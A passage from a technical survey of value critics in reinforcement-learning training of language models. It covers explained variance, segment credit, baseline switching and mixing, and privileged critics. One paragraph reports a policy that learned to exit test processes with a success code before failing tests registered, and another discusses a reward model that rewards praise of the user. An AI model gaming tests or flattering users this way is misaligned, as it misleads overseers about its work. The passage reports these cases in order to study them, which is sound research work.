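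This penalty alone doesn't make a flat critic the best one, because with unlimited data the true value is still the best prediction at every prefix. Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 50 percent and the outcome becomes certain halfway through the response. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, all from the error of its average prediction. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 in the first half and then 1 or 0. Its average prediction is 0.25 away from the outcome, which adds 0.0625 to the loss, and the variance of its predictions adds another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. Predicting the jump increases the variance but reduces the error of the average by more.

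However, a critic that has memorized a training response can output the response's final reward at every token, which makes both terms zero. The loss then favours flat predictions, even though they are useless on new responses.

Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring tokens have similar gradients. The last layer's gradient at each token is proportional to the prediction error times the hidden state. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so their hidden states are nearly the same. Their errors usually have the same sign too, because they share a target. An update therefore tends to move the predictions for nearby tokens up or down together.

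Their measurements support this account. Gradients at different tokens were closely aligned throughout training, and they were less similar when the tokens were farther apart. But flat predictions could also cause gradients to align, so these measurements can't show that the alignment causes the flat predictions.

### Training the critic at three positions

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose computing the critic's loss at only three positions per response, at 30, 60 and 90 percent of its length. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth, at 95 percent. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's objective doesn't change.

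Compared with ordinary PPO, the critic's squared error within responses was 36 percent lower at the 30 percent position, 11 percent lower at 60 percent and 21 percent lower at 90 percent. These are the positions that the method trains on, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. The policies also improved:

| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | PPO, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | maths | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
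| 4 billion parameters | other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | maths | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gains were much larger for the smaller model. In ablations with that model, using three, four or eight positions gave higher training rewards than using 16, 64 or all positions, although results varied noticeably between runs.

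The choice of positions mattered more than the explanations above suggest. Three random positions gave a maths score of 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random positions are usually far apart too, so reducing redundant gradients can't be the whole reason for the nine-point gap. Using fewer positions also leaves most of the variance penalty in place. If predictions rise steadily over a response, their variance at 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through is 72 percent of the variance over all tokens.

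Removing the position near the end raised the share of repetitive outputs from 1.1 to 18.3 percent and lowered the maths score by 1.5 points.

Choosing positions by their share of the final length can bias the critic, for the same reason as weighting responses equally. Suppose correct responses have 100 tokens, wrong ones have 900, and half of all responses are correct. If the first training position is 30% of the way through, it is token 30 in a correct response and token 270 in a wrong one, so the critic trains on token 30 only in correct responses. It would learn a value of 1 there, although the true value is 0.5 if the text so far gives no clue about whether the response will be correct. Real lengths vary more smoothly, so the bias should be smaller. Choosing positions at fixed token counts would avoid it.

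### Predicting changes in the log-odds

*TPPO* tries to improve the critic's changes by building them into its output. For a 0/1 reward, Bayes' rule gives the effect of one more token on the true value:

$$\operatorname{logit}V^\pi(s_{t+1})-\operatorname{logit}V^\pi(s_t)=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(y_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}V=\log\frac{V}{1-V}$ is the log-odds of success. A token that is twice as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds. The critic therefore outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability. It trains on final outcomes with a cross-entropy loss, so it needs no extra samples.

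With the policy fixed, this raised agreement with the Monte Carlo direction to 52.7 percent, from 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic trained on the same loss. Average maths scores rose much more, by 7.0 points over ordinary PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion one. Some of that gain may come from other changes, since an ordinary critic with the cross-entropy loss and outputs limited to between 0 and 1 also improved on ordinary PPO, though by less than the full method.

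*TPPO* also reports that the signs of its advantages agreed with the Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often. This is little evidence that the critic follows changes within a response, because at λ = 1 the outcome alone determines the advantage's sign whenever the prediction is strictly between 0 and 1. The improvement could come from keeping predictions in range, or from having fewer prefixes whose Monte Carlo value was exactly 0 or 1. The method currently can't use continuous reward-model scores.

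### Using differences as credit

CARL, the segment-based method in *Knowing When to Ask*, depends directly on changes in the critic's predictions. It divides a tool-using response into segments: writing a search query or some code, extracting the useful information from the output, and giving the final answer. With a 0/1 reward at the end, the advantages are

$$A_k=V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\ \text{ for earlier segments},\qquad A_N=R-V(s_N)\ \text{ for the last}.$$

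This is GAE with λ = 0, applied to segments instead of tokens. A good search can get positive credit even if the final answer is wrong, and a bad extraction can get negative credit in a successful response.

Using differences this way requires a better critic than using predictions as a baseline. At λ = 1, where predictions serve only as a baseline, the critic's errors cancel on average. In a difference, the error in the later prediction depends on what the policy has just written, so that error can systematically reward the wrong segments.

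The critic's errors are also larger relative to the signal in a difference between two prefix values than in a λ = 1 advantage. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent between prefixes. At a success rate of 50 percent, they raise the variance of a λ = 1 advantage only from 0.25 to 0.26. In a difference, they have a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly three times a true change of 0.05. An offset shared by neighbouring prefixes cancels in their difference, so only errors that vary within the response matter. A critic that gives every prefix the same value would assign no credit to the earlier segments.

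*Knowing When to Ask* tracked EV on held-out responses:

| PPO step | EV, 7 billion parameters | EV, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, after warmup | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

CARL's crossover with ordinary PPO near an EV of 0.60 doesn't show that the differences had become reliable by then. With a return variance of 0.25, an EV of 0.60 leaves a residual variance of 0.10. That residual could come entirely from luck, with a perfect critic, or entirely from critic errors with a standard deviation of 0.32.

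A check of the differences themselves was more encouraging. An annotator examined 300 search-and-extraction pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model. When the extraction kept the needed fact, the critic's prediction rose in 139 of 175 cases. When the search had found the fact but the extraction lost it, the prediction fell in 62 of 86 cases. The labels record whether the fact was present, not whether the true value changed, so a Monte Carlo check would be more direct.

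These results are much better than the near-chance results on maths, probably because the task is easier. The critic makes predictions at only a few points in each response, and a search result or an extraction changes the text a lot between those points.

Using differences improved scores substantially with a warmed-up critic. In runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and three seeds per setting, the average score over five tests was 48.0 at λ = 0, 48.1 at 0.1, 44.8 at 0.5 and 40.9 at 1. A small amount of averaging over later segments (λ = 0.1) did not lower the score, but using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) lowered it by about seven points.

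### Ranking and calibration

Two further measures, AUC and expected calibration error (ECE), help show what kind of mistakes a critic makes. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the critic gives a random success a higher prediction than a random failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ECE groups predictions into ranges, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gap between predicted and actual success rates across the ranges.

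A critic can have a high AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. If it predicts 0.51 before every success and 0.49 before every failure, its AUC is 1 but its calibration is very poor. If it always predicts the average success rate, its ECE is 0 but its AUC is 0.5.

*Knowing When to Ask* reports both for the critic's first prediction on each question, after three kinds of warmup. The last two columns give the final scores of the 7-billion-parameter policies on HotpotQA, a question-answering test:

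| Warmup | AUC | ECE | CARL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selected mix of questions | 0.93 | 0.043 | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| random questions | 0.72 | 0.137 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| none | 0.54 | 0.238 | 39.2 | 37.5 |

The AUC here measures how well the critic separates questions that the base model can sometimes answer without tools from those it never answered in five tries. This is narrower than the usual definition, and it doesn't measure how well the critic ranks successful and failed responses.

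Removing critic warmup lowered CARL's score by 8.7 points and PPO's by 5.3, which fits the argument that using differences between predictions requires a better critic. However, the PPO runs used λ = 0.95, so they also relied on later predictions, and the runs with weaker warmup had one seed each. Even with a poor starting critic, CARL outscored PPO, but by a smaller margin.

AUC alone isn't enough to judge a critic. The critic trained on random questions ranked the two types of question fairly well, but its squared error on the first prediction was 0.266. About half of the responses succeeded, so always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25, which makes this critic a worse baseline than a constant.

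*Knowing When to Ask* started PPO only after the critic reached an AUC of 0.70 and an explained variance of 0.45, and its estimates moved in the right direction after retrieval in at least 60 percent of cases. The critic trained on random questions would have passed the AUC requirement, so adding a limit on expected calibration error makes sense.

Like pooled EV, AUC over a whole batch can be high just because the critic separates easy prompts from hard ones. Comparing successful and failed responses to the same prompt, at the same token position, avoids this problem. With continuous rewards, a rank correlation between predictions and returns can replace AUC, and the average error within each range of predictions can replace ECE.

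## When explained variance is high and the policy still fails

Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts returns, and a failing policy's returns can be easy to predict. A run can therefore have an accurate critic even when the policy has stalled or collapsed.

EV is a fairly good measure of the critic itself. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of one critic on responses from ten policies. Across the checkpoints, EV had a correlation of 0.98 with within-problem AUC, which measures how well the critic ranks responses to the same problem. The correlation was 0.91 for the EV logged during training. However, both measures improve as a critic trains, so some correlation across checkpoints of one run is expected.

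Higher EV can also coincide with a better policy. When Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic extra information, EV rose most on Sudoku, where the final reward also improved most. But the policies also differed, so the better policies may have caused part of the EV gain.

### A faster critic and a flat reward in T1

When *T1* doubled the critic's learning rate in its 27-billion-parameter pathfinding runs, explained variance (EV) rose from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. A higher rate also made EV turn positive sooner, at step 30 instead of step 50.

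EV rose to only 0.11, but the variance of the critic's errors fell from 40 times the variance of the returns to 0.89 times. If critic noise had been the main obstacle, the reward should have improved.

*T1* attributes the result to the tasks and their verifiers. When most hard tasks earn the same zero, a better critic can't reveal partial progress that the verifier never rewards. In the extreme case, a policy always solves 10 percent of its tasks and never solves the others. A critic that learns which tasks the policy solves has an EV of 1, but every λ = 1 advantage is 0, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

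The team's later 122-billion-parameter model earned reward for each test it passed, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the earlier binary-reward run also differed in several other ways.

The later run also shows that high EV with a flat training reward isn't always a failure. Its EV settled above 0.7. Its training reward stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the last 60 steps, while its score on held-out tasks kept improving.

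### EV near 1 after a collapse in EasyPPO

In *EasyPPO*'s comparison, the categorical critic reached its highest EV on the coding task after the policy had collapsed. On the search task, its EV stayed positive while the policy declined. In the coding run with the full *EasyPPO* method, by contrast, EV and reward rose together.

A policy collapse can raise explained variance by making returns more predictable. Suppose a healthy policy solves half of its prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. After a collapse, it solves the easiest tenth of the prompts 95 percent of the time and never solves the rest. A third policy, included for comparison, always solves nine tenths of its prompts and solves the rest 5 percent of the time. The table shows how a perfect critic would score at the first token for each policy.

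| Policy | Success rate | Return variance | Value loss | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | 60% | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.38 |
| collapsed | 9.5% | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| nearly finished | 90.5% | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.94 |

The collapse cuts the value loss by 97 percent and more than doubles EV, even though the critic was perfect before and after. The last two policies, one collapsed and one that has nearly mastered its prompts, can be told apart only by their success rates. Their return variance, value loss and EV are the same, because swapping successes and failures changes none of them.

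### The critic in the experience-handoff study

*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* reports high explained variance after a collapse on four tasks. In the study, one language model attempts a task, writes a reflection on the attempt, edits a list of tips and tries again with the new tips. One of the methods, delayed-joint PPO, gives all four outputs the reward of the second attempt and uses a critic to compute advantages from that reward with λ = 0.95. The critic started from the policy's weights, had 10 warmup steps and used a learning rate ten times the policy's. All rewards came from automatic verifiers.

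On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the test score reached 0.66 before the training reward fell below 0.05. Test scores fell from 0.21 to almost zero on AppWorld, where the model operates apps through code, and from 0.08 to almost zero on MiniSWEBench, where it repairs software. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the score peaked at 0.53, compared with 0.99 for the study's own method. Explained variance was above 0.95 late in each run.

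The study concludes that a poorly fit critic doesn't explain the decline. The explained variance late in the run is weak evidence for this, because a collapse can make returns easy to predict. Explained variance from just before the reward began to fall would be more informative.

The high EV may also come from how it was calculated in the verl logs that the study used. If verl calculates EV against the λ = 0.95 targets instead of the observed returns, it mostly compares the critic's predictions with targets based on the critic's own predictions.

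This can produce a high EV even when there is nothing to predict. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens and earns 0. The critic outputs a small random number $v$ for each response, the same at every token and averaging 0 across responses. With $n$ tokens remaining, the λ = 0.95 target is $(1-0.95^n)v$, and it differs from the prediction by only $0.95^n v$. Averaged over all positions, this gives

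$$\mathrm{EV} \approx 1-\frac{0.0103}{0.970}\approx 0.99,$$

no matter how small $v$ is. Against the observed returns, EV would be undefined.

Other results in the study also make it hard to rule out the critic. Ordinary PPO used the same critic settings without the reflections or tips, and its test score fell to zero on Mastermind and MiniSWEBench. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 0.69 and 0.25. Both PPO methods use a critic and λ = 0.95, so their failures could come from bias in the advantages that this EV wouldn't reveal.

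Batches with identical rewards also make explained variance (EV) harder to interpret. Both PPO methods kept these batches, which become more common as a policy's reward approaches zero. The EV logged for such a batch depends on the software. The explained-variance functions from scikit-learn and Snowflake, a data-platform company, return 0.0 by default unless the predictions are perfect. A program that instead adds a small constant to the return variance to avoid dividing by zero will report an EV near 1 if the critic's errors are almost constant.

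### Predicting the reward without predicting quality

A critic learns to predict whatever rewards the grader gives, including mistaken ones. In an early delayed-joint PPO run on MBPP, the policy learned to end the test process with a success code before a failing test could register. The researchers fixed the grader and excluded that run. A critic trained on such rewards could predict a high return as soon as the program contained the exit command, even if the rest of the program didn't work.

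The same problem can occur with a learned reward model. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to any response that opens by praising the user. Other differences in score have a variance of 1, and the critic can't predict them. A critic that recognises only the praise has the following EV after the opening:

| Responses that open with praise | Rise in average score from praise | EV |
|---|---|---|
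| 10% | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 |

As the policy learns a trick that raises its score, explained variance rises and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. The quality of the answers need not change. A good critic may even help the policy learn the trick faster, because it removes other noise from the advantages.

Penalties for length or KL divergence can also raise EV. The remaining KL penalty shrinks as a response nears its end, so a critic can predict part of the return from the token's position. Suppose responses have equal length, the penalty is spread evenly over their tokens, and the reward model's scores have a variance of 1. Suppose also that the critic predicts the remaining penalty exactly but nothing about the score. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a KL divergence of 10 nats per response, its EV over all tokens is 0.02. At 100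 nats, it is 0.68. EV can therefore rise because the policy is drifting far from the reference model, which is often a concern in human-feedback training.

A length penalty has a similar effect if some prompts call for much longer answers than others. The critic can then predict the penalty from the prompt without predicting whether the answer will be good. Leaving the length penalty out of the critic's target, as the MiniCPM RL Team does, avoids this. For KL penalties, a simple check is to predict the returns from token position alone and compare the EV of those predictions with the critic's. If the critic's EV is no higher, the critic may have learned little beyond the size of the remaining penalty.

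These examples follow from the definition of EV. The studies discussed here don't measure how much reward-model errors or penalties change it in practice.

Some problems change the task or the data before it reaches the critic, so they don't affect the critic's accuracy. In one *T1* run, the agent failed 98.3 percent of the time when it tried to write a full summary of its earlier work. It then repeated that work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A critic could still predict the returns of an agent with such poor memory. *T1* also cancels the slowest attempts once a batch is full, and in one step it cancelled 48 of 561. EV is calculated only on the remaining attempts, so it can't show whether the policy is failing on the cancelled ones.

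### Low EV in a healthy run

A policy can also learn well when explained variance is low. If all prompts are equally hard, the critic has no differences between prompts to predict at the first token, but successes and failures still give the policy a useful signal.

Selecting prompts by difficulty can therefore lower EV. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A perfect critic's EV at the first token is then 0.33. If the team keeps only prompts with success rates between 40 and 60 percent, EV falls to 0.013. The critic is still perfect, and the policy may learn faster because fewer prompts have almost certain outcomes.

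EV is also low when the outcome is decided late in the response. Suppose the policy solves every prompt half of the time, and nothing in the first 90 percent of a response predicts the outcome. If the outcome then becomes certain, a perfect critic has an EV of 0 before that point, 1 after it, and 0.10 over all tokens.

Published examples of healthy runs with low EV are scarce. The closest are the runs in *Knowing When to Ask*, where held-out EV took about 100 to 150 steps to reach 0.60. *EVPO* uses the sign of EV to tell whether the critic helps or hurts. This tests the critic, so a low positive EV doesn't mean the policy is failing.

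### Measurements to read alongside EV

The reward, return variance and value loss help distinguish these cases, especially when the log also separates return variance between prompts from return variance among responses to the same prompt.

| Situation | EV | Reward | Return variance | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collapsed policy | can be high | has fallen | often low | often very low |
| nearly all prompts mastered | can be high | high | low | very low |
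| tasks give no useful signal | can be high | flat | very little within prompts | low with a good critic |
| critic predicts mainly penalties | high | penalties grow, score may not improve | rises with the penalties | about the variance of the score |
| EV uses the critic's own predictions as targets | high | any | may be low for observed returns | lower against targets than observed returns |
| healthy run with equally hard prompts | low | rising | mostly within prompts | close to the return variance |

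The value loss and return variance in this table should use observed returns unless otherwise noted. In human-feedback training, the log should show the reward model's score and the penalties separately, because their sum can hide a change in either one.

Even a rising reward doesn't prove that the policy is getting better, because the policy may have learned to exploit the reward. *T1* recommends judging the critic by EV and the policy by passed tests, task completion and held-out evaluation. The RLinf documentation similarly recommends the raw success rate as the "truest measure of task performance". Human-feedback training often has no success rate, so the closest equivalent is to collect new human comparisons of responses from different checkpoints. Scoring those responses with the reward model used in training would repeat its mistakes.

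## Deciding whether to use, blend or drop the critic

A team with a poor critic can repair it, subtract the group mean instead, as GRPO does, or mix the two baselines. The best option depends on how much the critic improves on the group mean in that run and how much compute and memory it uses.

### What each baseline offers

A critic, unlike the group mean, can give different tokens different credit, but Monte Carlo checks suggest that critics often do this badly on maths.

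A critic also needs only one response per prompt, so a batch of a given size can cover more prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, derive what this is worth. For $B$ responses in total, $m$ per prompt, and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the covariance of the batch gradient is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\left(\Sigma_w+m\,\Sigma_b\right).$$

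Here $\Sigma_w$ measures how much gradients vary among responses to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. If $\Sigma_b$ is a tenth the size of $\Sigma_w$, going from one response per prompt to eight raises the variance by 64 percent. Choi and colleagues also measured an increase with a 7-billion-parameter model, and it was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

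Groups also cause delays, because a group is complete only when its slowest response finishes, whereas a critic can evaluate each response as soon as it arrives. This matters most for agents, whose attempts vary widely in length.

The group mean needs no second model or warmup, and it can't become outdated as the policy changes, because it comes from the current batch. Its main weakness is sampling noise. With a success rate of $p$, the mean reward of the other $K-1$ responses in a group of $K$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(K-1)}$. At a success rate of 50 percent, that is 0.19 for groups of eight and 0.13 for groups of 16.

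An error of 0.19 raises the variance of the first token's advantage by only a seventh compared with a perfect baseline. Most of that variance comes from randomness in how the response continues, which no baseline at the first token can predict. Replacing a group of eight responses with a critic can therefore gain little at the start of a response. Larger gains have to come from later tokens or from using the other seven responses for new prompts.

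### T1's trial of GRPO

Before choosing PPO, the *T1* team tried GRPO on the same 15,000 terminal tasks, with the same reward and hardware budget. The training reward fluctuated without a trend. The team scored two checkpoints on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from steps 10 and 20, and each solved 46 of the 89 tasks (51.7 percent).

The later PPO run scored 56.2 percent (50 tasks) at step 10 and between 55.1 and 57.3 percent from step 20 to step 60. PPO was ahead of GRPO by only about four tasks, and repeated evaluations of one checkpoint can differ by about three. PPO's large improvements came at steps 70 and 110, and there are no GRPO scores from that late in training. PPO also started with a warmed-up critic.

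*T1* partly attributes GRPO's weak result to groups in which every attempt fails, since all their advantages are zero. A perfect critic would predict 0 for such a task and would also give zero advantages, but PPO uses one attempt on the task, while GRPO uses a whole group. The reward in this trial also counted passed tests, so attempts that failed the full task could still earn different rewards. The argument is stronger for a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1.

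### Memory and compute

A critic needs much more memory than a frozen model of the same size, because training it requires gradients and optimizer state. *T1* puts training memory at 6 bytes per parameter for weights and gradients and 12 for the optimizer. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter critic needs 126 GB before activations, as does a policy of the same size. The frozen reference and reward models add only 14 GB each.

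| Run with 7-billion-parameter models | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| human feedback, with reference and reward models | 280 GB | 154 GB |
| verifier, no KL penalty | 252 GB | 126 GB |

The second row agrees with the estimate from Choi and colleagues that a full-size critic roughly doubles memory and optimization cost.

By the same calculation, the critic alone needs about 2.2 TB at 122 billion parameters. *T1* avoided extra GPUs by moving whichever network was inactive out of GPU memory. Memory was still tight, and under the team's first configuration, the first joint update ran out of memory inside the critic.

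Venkatraman and colleagues instead ran their critic on two additional machines with eight H200 GPUs each, one to train it and one to compute its predictions. That raised the total from two machines to four on the smallest task and from four to six on the largest. One machine can do both jobs, but then training and prediction have to wait for each other. They compared the critic with the group mean at an equal number of sampled responses, which doesn't account for the extra hardware.

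A critic can also be smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was. Choi and colleagues go much further and use a linear regression whose inputs are the policy's hidden states and the entropy of its predictions. With a maths verifier and a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method reached an average score of 50.1, compared with 49.3 for PPO with a full-size critic. The regression gives only one baseline per response, so it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens. If it can still match PPO, the critic's main contribution on these problems may have been estimating how hard each prompt was.

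### EVPO's switching rule

*EVPO* keeps a critic but uses it only when explained variance (EV) is positive. For each prompt in a batch, the method does the following:

1. Sample a group of responses and score them.
2. Compute EV from the group's returns and the critic's stored predictions.
3. If EV is above 0, subtract the critic's prediction at each token. Otherwise, subtract the group's mean return from every token.
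4. Update the policy, and train the critic whichever baseline was used.

The rule comes from the Kalman filter, a method for combining two noisy estimates by giving more weight to the more accurate one. If $P_A$ is the variance of the critic's errors and $P_B$ is the variance of the true values, the ideal weight on the mean is $P_A/(P_A+P_B)$. Neither variance is directly observable during a run, but the sign of EV shows which is larger, so *EVPO* rounds the weight to 0 or 1.

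With $R$ for the return noise, the resulting advantage variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)=R+\min(P_A,P_B).$$

Using the critic alone gives $R+P_A$, and using the mean alone gives $R+P_B$. In theory, then, the rule never has a higher variance than the better of these two.

The researchers tested it on four tasks with automatic scoring. The games and the shopping task used a 3-billion-parameter model, and the maths task a 7-billion-parameter one. The table shows each method's best validation success rate, in percent:

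| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| *EVPO* | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

(WebShop asks the model to find and buy a product that matches a description.)

*EVPO* did best on every task. Its lead on Sokoban is too large to dismiss, but the maths result is much weaker evidence. Each validation set had only 32 problems or puzzles, sampled 16 times each, so one maths problem accounts for 3.1 points of the score. The lead over GRPO in maths is 3.7 points. Choosing the best checkpoint on those same problems also inflates the scores.

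The comparison with GRPO may also be unfair. The researchers chose learning rates by how much PPO improved on the untrained model, then used the same rates for GRPO. On Sokoban, GRPO gained less than two points over the untrained model, so it may have been badly tuned. The PPO runs had no separate critic warmup, although warmup helped PPO in the team's other experiments on the two games. Warmup alone may therefore provide some of the gain over PPO.

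A switching threshold of 0 gave the best result on both tasks tested, compared with −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Higher thresholds led to a late collapse, and lower ones slowed early training.

This agrees with the theory about the best threshold, but the effects are larger than the theory predicts. A threshold of 0.1 changes the decision only when EV is between 0 and 0.1. In that range, using the mean gives at most 11 percent more advantage variance than using the critic. With a threshold of 0.2, the increase is at most 25 percent. It isn't clear why such small increases would make training collapse, though differences between runs could partly explain it.

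### Limits of the variance guarantee

The guarantee applies to the exact EV, but the rule uses an estimate from one group of responses. Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 50 percent and a useless critic predicts 0.3 or 0.7 at random for each response. Its exact EV is −0.16, so the rule should never use it. Now take groups of two in which one response succeeds and the other fails:

| Prediction for the success | Prediction for the failure | Estimated EV | Baseline used | Advantage of the success |
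|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | positive | critic | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | negative | mean | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | mean | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | mean | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the rule uses the useless critic a quarter of the time. Larger groups make this less common but don't rule it out.

The example also shows that the rule introduces a bias: the average advantage of a success is 0.45, but it would be 0.5 in these groups if either baseline were used throughout. The rule picks the critic exactly when its random predictions happen to match the outcomes, so subtracting those predictions removes some of the real signal. The usual proof that a baseline adds no bias doesn't apply, because the rule uses the returns to choose which baseline to subtract from them. In this example, the update is smaller but still has the right direction. However, the reduction can differ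 between prompts and between tokens, which changes how much each contributes to the batch gradient.

Choosing the baseline from the previous batch's EV would remove this bias. Pooling several batches would also reduce the noise, although pooled EV doesn't compare the critic with each group's mean. EV within a group is always 0 at the first token, so the rule would never choose the critic there.

Because EV ignores constant offsets, the rule can also choose a critic that ranks a prompt's responses slightly better than chance but is 0.4 too low on all of them, even when the group mean is much closer to the true value. EV also has to be computed against observed returns rather than λ-return targets. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, EV against λ = 0.99 targets quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was still unstable, so a switch based on that EV would keep choosing the critic.

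Lower advantage variance doesn't guarantee a better policy. The noise in an update also depends on the size of each token's gradient, which explained variance doesn't measure. A noisy advantage matters more on a token with a large gradient than on one the policy was almost certain to choose, where the gradient is small. Once noise no longer limits progress, reducing it further may change little.

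### TETHER's mixed baseline

Venkatraman and colleagues replace the switch with a weighted average, which they call TETHER:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,B+\rho\,V(s_t).$$

$B$ is the mean reward of the responses in the group, excluding the one being evaluated. The baseline is this mean at $\rho=0$ and the critic's prediction at $\rho=1$.

After each batch, least squares finds the weight that would have predicted the returns best:

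$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum (R-B)(V-B)}{\sum (V-B)^2},$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where $R$ is the response's return. The new weight is 95 percent of the old one plus 5 percent of this estimate, and it applies only from the next batch onward. No return therefore affects its own baseline, which avoids the bias in *EVPO*'s rule. Unlike EV, the fit also penalizes constant offsets.

A mixture can be more accurate than either baseline if their errors are different. Suppose the success rate is 50 percent, groups have eight responses, and the critic's errors at the first token have a standard deviation of 0.15 and are independent of the group's:

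| Baseline | Standard deviation of its error | Advantage variance |
|---|---|---|
| mean of the other seven | 0.19 | 0.286 |
| critic | 0.15 | 0.273 |
| mixture with $\rho$ = 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.264 |
| perfect | 0 | 0.250 |

The mixture's error is clearly smaller, but it lowers the advantage variance by only 3 percent compared with the critic alone.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER with 4-billion-parameter models on four tasks with 0/1 verifiers, using two or three seeds per task. It reached higher reward than the critic alone on all four. It did better than the group mean on a mix of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, about the same on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku.

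TETHER gave the critic its largest weight on Sudoku, even though using the critic alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that a poor critic held back the policy early in training and that the policy never caught up. TETHER starts at $\rho=0$, so it avoids most of that early damage.

TETHER's weight changes slowly, so if the critic suddenly gets worse, TETHER will keep relying on it for a while. If the best weight jumped from 0 to 1, the actual weight would reach only 0.64 after 20 batches. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that *EVPO*'s switch may be better when the critic changes quickly or when batches are too small to fit a weight. Their comparison of the two methods is theoretical.

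### Critics that see the answer

Venkatraman and colleagues use the term "privileged value function" for a critic that sees hidden information, such as the correct answer. The finished model doesn't use the critic, so it doesn't need this information.

The extra information $z$ must not depend on the token that the policy is about to choose. More precisely, if $z$ is independent of $y_t$ given the text so far, then

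$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big]=0,$$

and at λ = 1 the average policy gradient is unchanged. A reference answer or a grading rubric meets this condition because it exists before the response does. Other responses to the same prompt are allowed too, along with their rewards, because the policy samples them independently. The response's own later tokens, its reward and any later feedback on it are not allowed.

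Choi and colleagues tested a baseline that breaks this rule. Their regression reads features of a finished response, so they normally sample two responses per prompt and predict each one's baseline from the other's features. When they used a response's own features for its own baseline, the average maths score fell from 50.1 to 40.7. A response that looks likely to be correct then gets a higher baseline, which cancels some of the credit for the tokens that made it look that way. The lower-scoring version also sampled one response per prompt instead of two, but that doesn't explain most of the drop, because a similar version that used only features of the prompt scored 47.5.

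In the experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, the privileged critic gave the highest reward in all four settings. The improvement was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn and the critic was given the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to determine whether a partly filled grid can still lead to a solution, which is almost as hard as solving the puzzle. On the program task, the critic was given the other three responses in the group and their rewards, and it went from slightly worse than the group mean to better. However, this critic cannot be used until the whole group is finished, so it loses one of its main advantages.

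Qi and colleagues found that the benefit of giving the critic extra information depends on the task and the amount of data. When they gave it the reference answers to about 40,300 maths problems, EV rose, training was faster and the policy scored higher on AIME 2025. With only 1,460 problems, EV and the training reward also improved, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined, so the policy was overfitting sooner. On open-ended prompts, showing the critic the grading rubric raised EV without improving the policy.

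### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Comparisons between PPO and GRPO often use a critic with known faults. Qi and colleagues tried to fix these first, with a recipe that they call Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO):

1. Clip the policy's update by the change in a token's probability, instead of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.
2. Keep the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards.
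3. Train the critic on observed returns (λ = 1).
4. Leave the advantages unwhitened.
5. For a response of $L$ tokens, set the policy's λ to $1-1/(0.4L)$.
6. Show the critic the answer, solution or rubric if one is available and overfitting isn't a concern.

The first change matters because ratio clipping allows a much smaller absolute increase in probability for rare tokens than for common ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before the clip removes its gradient, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6.

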